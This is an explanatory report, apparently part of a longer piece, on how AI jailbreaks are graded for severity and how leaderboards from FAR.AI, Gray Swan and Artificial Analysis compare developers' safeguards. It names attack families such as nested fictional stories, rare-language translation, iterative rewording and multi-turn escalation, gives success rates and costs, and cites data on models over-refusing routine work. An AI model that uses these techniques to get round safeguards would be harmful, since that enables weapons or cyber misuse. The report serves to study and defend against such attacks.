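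In July Moussouris criticized the result, writing that developers should not build "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". She argued that the bugs remain in the software whether or not a model will look for them, and that adversaries keep looking. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but objected to the process. He wrote on LinkedIn that the episode was part of a pattern of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

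### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Much of the argument in June was about how to describe the bypass. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that it was narrow and did not break the safeguards as a whole. The administration called it a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", but neither description indicated how much damage the bypass could do.

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic used its three grades of jailbreak (minor, narrow harmful and universal) as a rough measure of severity. Minor jailbreaks mostly get through requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, though some reach ambiguous requests just beyond that safety margin. The company usually rates narrow harmful ones as low to moderate, because they let an attacker do only one thing, and it considers universal ones the most serious. It graded every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported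 by then, including Amazon's, as minor.

The grades are easy to explain, but they combine two separate properties: how many requests a technique unlocks and how harmful the answers are. A technique that reliably unlocks everything in the safety margin and nothing worse would be broad but almost harmless. One that works only once could still be disastrous if the answer describes an unknown flaw in software that runs half the world's banks. A scale that scores breadth and harm separately can describe both techniques.

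### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A few days later, Anthropic published a first draft of such a scale, which it was developing with partners in Glasswing. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. The level depends on four scores:

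| Score | What it measures | Lowest when | Highest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
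| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is public, or easy enough to guess |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. If a jailbroken model gives ten possible attacks and only an expert could pick out the two that work, the capability gain score goes down. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much an attacker who already has the technique must know about prompting.

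Writing $G$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ for the four scores in the order of the table, the rule is

$$\text{level} \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } G = 0,\\[2pt] \ge f(G+B+W+D) & \text{if } G > 0,\end{cases}$$

where $f$ converts the total into a level. If there is no capability gain, the scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum. Assessors can raise the level but can't lower it. They might do so if a narrow technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to stop the technique, or if it becomes more dangerous in combination with other known jailbreaks.

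In the Amazon case, the result depends heavily on the first score, capability gain. The technique was easy to use and, after a week of news coverage, easy to find out about, so it would score high on ease and discoverability. On Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain was zero, which makes the level 0 regardless of the other scores. An assessor who thought the technique gave even a slight advantage over other tools would have to add those high scores, and might arrive at a much higher level. The scale alone would therefore not have settled the dispute in June, but it would have made clear that both sides first needed to test other models on the same tasks.

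Once $G$ is above zero, high scores on the other measures can make up for a low one. A simple, public technique with a small capability gain could score higher overall than a secret, laborious one that gives expert-level help. That ranking may be right for deciding what to fix first, since many people could use the simple technique today. The scale relies on assessors to raise the level for a rare technique with terrible results.

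### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is software that programs use to keep records of what they do. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. So many programs contained Log4j that companies all over the world had to search their systems for it.

In the example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell, which no other tool or model can find at the time. The attacker now has a way into an enormous number of systems that no one knows how to defend, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak gets a high level. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same finding, the capability gain and the level are both zero, because attackers can already look up the flaw and every security scanner detects it.

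The model does the same thing both times, but the level changes because the baseline has changed. A jailbreak's severity is limited by how much it adds to what people already have. This is also why Anthropic compared Fable 5 with eight other models and lets it look for flaws that widely available models can already find.

### Two other proposals

Several days before the controls ended, CNAS had suggested four criteria of its own for the government to use. Three of them resemble Anthropic's. "Universality" corresponds to breadth. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the answers are, and abilities that are already available score low. "Diffusion" measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, which covers discoverability and part of ease of weaponisation.

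The fourth, "depth", has no direct counterpart in the CJS. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out as an agent. This seems worth scoring separately, because a user's lack of skill matters much less when an agent does the work, as in RAND's test of Claude Code.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, also proposed a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These match the first three scores in Anthropic's draft. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is the standard way to rate flaws in ordinary software, from 0 to 10.

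Comparing jailbreaks with software flaws is useful up to a point. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS and in two newer systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will soon exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams wanted these as well as CVSS, which suggests that a severity score alone isn't enough to decide how to respond. CVSS also separates a base score, for properties of the flaw that stay the same, from adjustments for current conditions, such as whether attackers have working code. Anthropic's draft combines fixed and changing factors. Breadth is mostly fixed for a technique on a given model, while capability gain and discoverability can change in a week.

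### Problems with a moving baseline

It makes sense to measure a jailbreak against existing tools, because if attackers can get the same answer from a model they have downloaded, blocking it on Fable 5 only inconveniences defenders. But the method depends on knowing what attackers already have, which is hard to establish.

A tool's existence doesn't mean that a particular attacker can use it. The same jailbreak adds little for a skilled criminal group that already has every public tool, but a great deal for a teenager who has only a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline for assessing AI risks an open question and suggested that companies might need common practices. A scale that scores capability gain raises the same question. Anthropic's wording leans towards an expert baseline, since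 the top score goes to jailbreaks that help people who already know the field.

These comparisons can also be circular. Suppose two companies' models can each break into 60% of a set of test systems when jailbroken, and no other tool can break into more than 20%. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both find a capability gain of zero, even though the share of systems attackers can break into has risen from 20% to 60%. Assessors can avoid this by counting only what other models do without a jailbreak, as Anthropic did in its statement of 12 June.

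Gradual progress is harder to deal with. Suppose again that attackers start at 20%. A new model reaches 28% when jailbroken, a gain of 8 points, which an assessor might call minor. Some months later an open-weight model also reaches 28%, and this becomes the baseline. The next jailbroken model reaches 36%, again a gain of 8 points. After five rounds attackers are at 60%, a total rise of 40 points, although each jailbreak was correctly scored as a gain of only 8.

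The moving baseline is right for a developer deciding whether to block a technique today, because it shows what blocking would prevent. A government deciding how fast hospitals and power companies must improve their defences needs to know what attackers can do in total, so it should compare with a fixed date. Reporting both numbers would take little extra work, since assessors have to test the jailbroken model anyway.

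A developer can also benefit from delay when the baseline moves. If open-weight models stay only four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, a jailbreak that unlocks a unique capability in January may offer nothing new by summer, even if the developer has done nothing about it. Severity scores should therefore be dated, and a developer shouldn't get credit when a score falls because competitors caught up.

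Finally, a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describes the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. The companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for repairs, and don't promise to act. Because assessors can only raise a level, developers have somewhat less room to score low. But that rule doesn't limit the first score, where judging that other tools can do the same reduces everything to 0.

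CNAS would give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency. They would collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each technique and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. People who don't sell the model would then be producing most of the evidence needed for a capability-gain score. CNAS would match the response to the risk, with options ranging from a simple repair to identity checks on users to complete withdrawal. In June the government went straight to export controls, and Anthropic's full comparison with other models came out 18 days later.

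## July to December 2026: comparing safeguards across developers

Anthropic's draft scale and similar proposals grade one jailbreak at a time. A government or business choosing between models also wants to know how well each developer's safeguards hold up against the same attacks. By December 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI, the security company Gray Swan and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis were publishing such comparisons. All three count how often models give restricted help, and that count depends heavily on the test setup.

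### What changes an attack success rate

The choice of test requests can make two models look similarly safe or very different. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists safety scores, with 1 being the safest. On the SimpleSafetyTests requests, GPT-5 scored 1.00 and Grok-4 scored 0.92. On HarmBench, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok-4 scored 0.40. Grok-4 still averaged 0.84 over five tests because it did well on the ones for social bias and over-refusal.

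The number of attempts matters too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, compares eight attacks on three small open-weight models with the same 50 harmful requests. One attack places the request inside nested fictional stories, and another uses a model to reword it repeatedly. On Vicuna, rewording led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the stories were allowed only one. When each was allowed at most five, the stories led by 50 points. For the second comparison, the researchers also reduced the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

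Attackers also differ in skill and in how long they keep talking. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 closed models. In longer conversations, the success rate rose from 2% to 11% against Claude Opus 4.5, from 3% to 25% against GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points against Gemini 3 Pro. Three Amazon models were easier to break with a single message. Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a drop of 45 percentage points in the success rate of longer conversations. A business that buys a product built on that model may be unable to tell whether reasoning is switched on.

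The grader can change the result most of all. The October study graded its answers in three ways. One program looked only for refusal phrases, a trained classifier scored how risky each answer was, and a Qwen3 model followed the StrongREJECT instructions, which reward specific and convincing answers. These are average success rates over the three models:

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Risk classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
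|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Prompt refined by a second model | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Nested fictional stories | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |
| All eight attacks | 68% | 20% | 27% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to two graders and the worst according to the third. The researchers read the final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. The third grader was not always the strictest, since it counted far more successes for stories and persuasion than the classifier did. The researchers had no human labels for these answers, so they could show that the graders disagreed but not how often each was wrong.

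Extra attempts also give a grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 2% of useless answers as successes, and an attack that never works is tried 20 times on each request. If the mistakes are independent, the grader will record at least one success on about a third of the requests. This makes one of the study's more worrying results harder to interpret. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when asked once, in plain words. When the researchers asked 100 times, the phrase-matching program counted a success on every request and the StrongREJECT-style grader on half of them. Some of those successes are probably real, but some of the answers were incoherent or off topic.

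### JailMeter and the definition of success

Researchers have not agreed on what a grader should look for. Huang and colleagues, who published the JailMeter grading method in July 2026, list the criteria used in seven well-known attack studies, and only two of the seven use the same ones. Zou and colleagues, who tested gibberish found by automated search, counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Shen and colleagues asked whether the answer responded to the question, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had a model judge how harmful and compliant the answer was. The three success rates therefore measure different quantities.

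JailMeter counts a success only if the model understood the request and answered it completely. One model splits the answer into pieces, and another selects those that bear on the original question. Two more models then rate the selection for relevance, $s_{\mathrm{rel}}$, and conciseness, $s_{\mathrm{con}}$, each from 0 to 1. The program combines the ratings as

$$\text{quality} = s_{\mathrm{rel}} - \beta\,(1-s_{\mathrm{con}}),$$

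where $\beta$ sets the penalty for leftover padding. It revises the selection until the quality stops improving, and a final model judges what remains. In a role-play answer, this should strip out the dialogue and scenery and leave only the instructions, if there are any.

To test the method, the researchers ran 60 harmful questions through 11 attacks on GPT-4o mini, discarded the answers with refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. These are the hard cases, so JailMeter's 97% agreement with the labels is impressive. But the same people wrote the criterion and the labels, and another team might label some answers differently. For attacks that run over several turns, they labelled only the last answer, so they could miss an attack that extracts the Calder & Finch syrup recipe one ingredient per turn.

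### FAR.AI: the price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to measure how much work an attacker has to do. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four leading models in June and July 2026. The team collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources, that a program can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by one experienced red-teamer.

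The full test has 360 requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are plainly malicious, and the other half are for technical details that have little legitimate use. Two outside specialists reviewed each request in the second half. An attack counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one subject. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers dropped weak attacks after small preliminary tests.

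| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks and the random ones did best in the same subjects, so experience mostly helped the expert exploit the same weaknesses more often.

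The reported successes are fairly reliable. Three automatic graders had to agree that an answer complied, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content. On 600 answers that the team had labelled by hand, the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and not count as universal. The miss rate is probably lower for attacks that produce clear, complete answers, because otherwise so many of the expert's attacks could hardly have passed. Still, the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, where the expert had found ten for Grok 4.3, deserves less confidence than the high counts elsewhere.

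The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also don't rule out working jailbreaks. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. In a collection of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000 working jailbreaks. A thousand failures do show that such jailbreaks are rare, so finding one by random search would take many attempts.

A capable attacker would adapt to the model's responses rather than search at random, but Timm and colleagues left out every method that does this because running such a search for each request would have cost too much. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not made as hard as possible. OpenAI may have repaired the universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 before its release, but those jailbreaks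 suggest that $14,000 is a poor guide to what a skilled team would have to spend.

The dollar figures also leave out the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the tests took several hundred thousand prompts and that the figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not a market price. An attacker who spends $58 on failed jailbreaks while seeking help with a chemical weapon may lose the account before finding one that works. No one checked whether the answers were correct. The labellers were not specialists in these subjects and judged only whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess.

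### Gray Swan: the chance of success on one attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models. For 54 of them, it gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons, using both single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan keeps the test requests private so that developers can't train on them. Its reports from November 2026 include three of the newest models:

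| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

OpenAI's models did better than Google's, as in FAR.AI's test four months earlier, but the gap looks much smaller. This may be partly because Gemini 4 Neon is better protected than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the two measures would differ even for the same model. A success rate of 6% could mean that every attack works 6% of the time, or that six attacks in 100 always work and the rest never do. An attacker who knows which six work would much prefer the second model, and FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is designed to distinguish these two cases.

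A small difference per attempt also matters less to someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 20 of them would succeed at least once 69% of the time at Gemini 4 Neon's rate for chemical weapons, and 25% of the time at GPT-6.2 Astra's. After 100 attempts, the chances would be over 99% and 76%. These are overestimates because some requests are much harder than others, but the ratio between the two models' chances still shrinks as attempts increase.

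Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, contestants broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest of the 24 models to break, in 11.4%. In a set of results covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model. The participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8% worked. That average success rate is higher than a typical beginner could expect and lower than the best attackers can achieve.

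### Artificial Analysis: refusing and answering

Neither comparison penalises a model for refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces a Safety Index that does. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. The requests, some harmful and some harmless, concern harms that almost everyone condemns, including mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and the abuse of children. A model's score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

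A single score like this can hide how many harmful requests a model lets through, which is the figure that matters most for security. Suppose, for illustration, that refusing harmful requests makes up two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones makes up the rest. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 86. A model that refuses 85% and answers 95% scores 88, although it lets through 15 times as many harmful requests. The second model may well be the better choice for a homework assistant with little dangerous knowledge, but it clearly isn't if the model could help build a weapon.

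How testers count blocked requests also affects the balance. The index includes an adapted version of FORTRESS, a test from Scale Labs. When a filter blocks a request, the original test counts the result as safe if the request was harmful, but doesn't count it as over-refusal if the request was harmless. Under that rule, a service whose filter blocks too much would look good on both measures, even though its users would have harmless requests refused.

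These refusals can fall on the wrong tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes tests of 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the dangerous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as dangerous ones, so a high refusal rate alone is poor evidence of safety.

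Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without classifiers. These unequal conditions seem the right choice because attackers face them too.

### What the comparisons have in common

The three comparisons suit different decisions:

| Comparison | Attacker it resembles | Best used for |
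|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Someone who combines known techniques to find a reusable jailbreak | Finding out whether a developer has neglected known attacks |
| Gray Swan | Someone making one attempt with an attack from a capable source | Following the resistance of new models over time |
| Artificial Analysis | An ordinary user, or someone trying common disguises | Choosing a model that is both cautious and useful |

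All three include weapons of mass harm, and none tests a determined expert who spends weeks on one model. They also test each model as a service with its filters in place, except where Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without any. Their results agree most clearly that safeguards differ greatly between developers, and a fourth source supports this. F5 Labs (2026), part of a security vendor, found in July that the average performance of the latest flagship models lay between roughly 38% and 53%, while their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. In August, Fable 5 entered the security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (F5 Labs, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, 2026).

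Simpler tests had not shown much of this gap between models. *A Safety Report*, an academic evaluation of models from early 2026, gave GPT-5.2 an average safe rate of 92% and Gemini 3 Pro 88%. Their successors differed far more in FAR.AI's test a few months later. The models had changed in between, but an average over standard requests is also a poor measure of how a model responds to a good jailbreak.

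The ranking may not hold for other kinds of request. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Its staff tried to get four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to help with violent attacks and the sabotage of essential services. All four refused at first, but in less than 12 hours on each service, the investigators obtained information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. Some of it may have been easy to find elsewhere. Even so, Claude and ChatGPT, whose developers did best in FAR.AI's test, stopped refusing when investigators kept the conversation going on subjects with less protection than biological weapons.

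These rankings can also go out of date within days. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio reports that scores changed from one day to the next and takes this as evidence that developers were adjusting their safeguards. Since FAR.AI's July tests, Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, OpenAI has moved to GPT-6.2 and Google to Gemini 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but this is the developer's own assessment and doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

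### Does the weakest model undo the others' safeguards?

FAR.AI argues that an attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another, so that everyone's safety depends on the weakest leading model within reach. A simple formula makes the argument more exact. If model $i$ would give an attacker help worth $a_i$ once unlocked, and unlocking it costs $c_i$, then an attacker with a budget of $b$ can get

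$$\max\{\,a_i : c_i \le b\,\}.$$

Suppose three models can give an attacker 60, 50 and 30 points of help. Unlocking the first costs $14,000 and unlocking the second costs $278. The third is free to use because it is an open-weight model whose refusals someone has already trained away. An attacker with $300 can unlock the second model and get 50 points. Making the first model ten times as expensive to unlock wouldn't affect this attacker, but raising the cost of unlocking the second to $14,000 would leave them with only the third model's 30 points.

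But the best model's safeguards still matter in this example, because without them the attacker would have 60 points. They deprive the attacker of the difference in ability between the best model and the best poorly protected one, which can be large. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on a general index of ability, against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The index doesn't measure skill at building weapons or breaking into networks, but probably only the best models can do some tasks. Fable's safeguards add much less protection for a task that the median model can already do.

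The argument also depends on attackers searching efficiently for a weaker model. Some will, especially organised groups. Someone acting on impulse may use only the app already on their phone, and each new service an attacker tries gives another company a chance to notice them. FAR.AI's own post describes a race between finding a weak model and giving up or getting caught. A strong safeguard on a popular service can therefore stop some people even when a weaker model is available, though it can't be relied on to stop the most determined.

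Improving the weakest closed model also has limited benefit, because attackers can turn to the next weakest and eventually to open-weight models. If open models are only months behind, better safeguards on Grok or Gemini would delay attackers by those months. This still seems worth doing, because FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Its proposed Minimal Standard includes only these defences, and governments could require it when they buy AI services.

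A developer can use the weakest-model argument as an excuse not to improve its own safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies have begun to assess the risk their models add relative to competitors' models. If two companies have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that fixing its own would achieve little while the other's remained available, even though fixing both would achieve a great deal. A common minimum standard would remove the excuse, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

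### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic had done as well as any company in FAR.AI's test, but filters that are adequate for one model may not be adequate for a more capable one.

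Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had announced the public release of Fable 5.2. The pause covers new models, so attackers can still use anything they can already unlock. It also makes honest users wait for abilities that most of them would never misuse. Better filters would have to catch more attacks without blocking more legitimate work.

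The pause keeps anyone who would have jailbroken a public version of Anthropic's next model from getting its help. This protection matters most while no other available model can do the same things. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that costs $300 to jailbreak, the pause will protect the public only until then.
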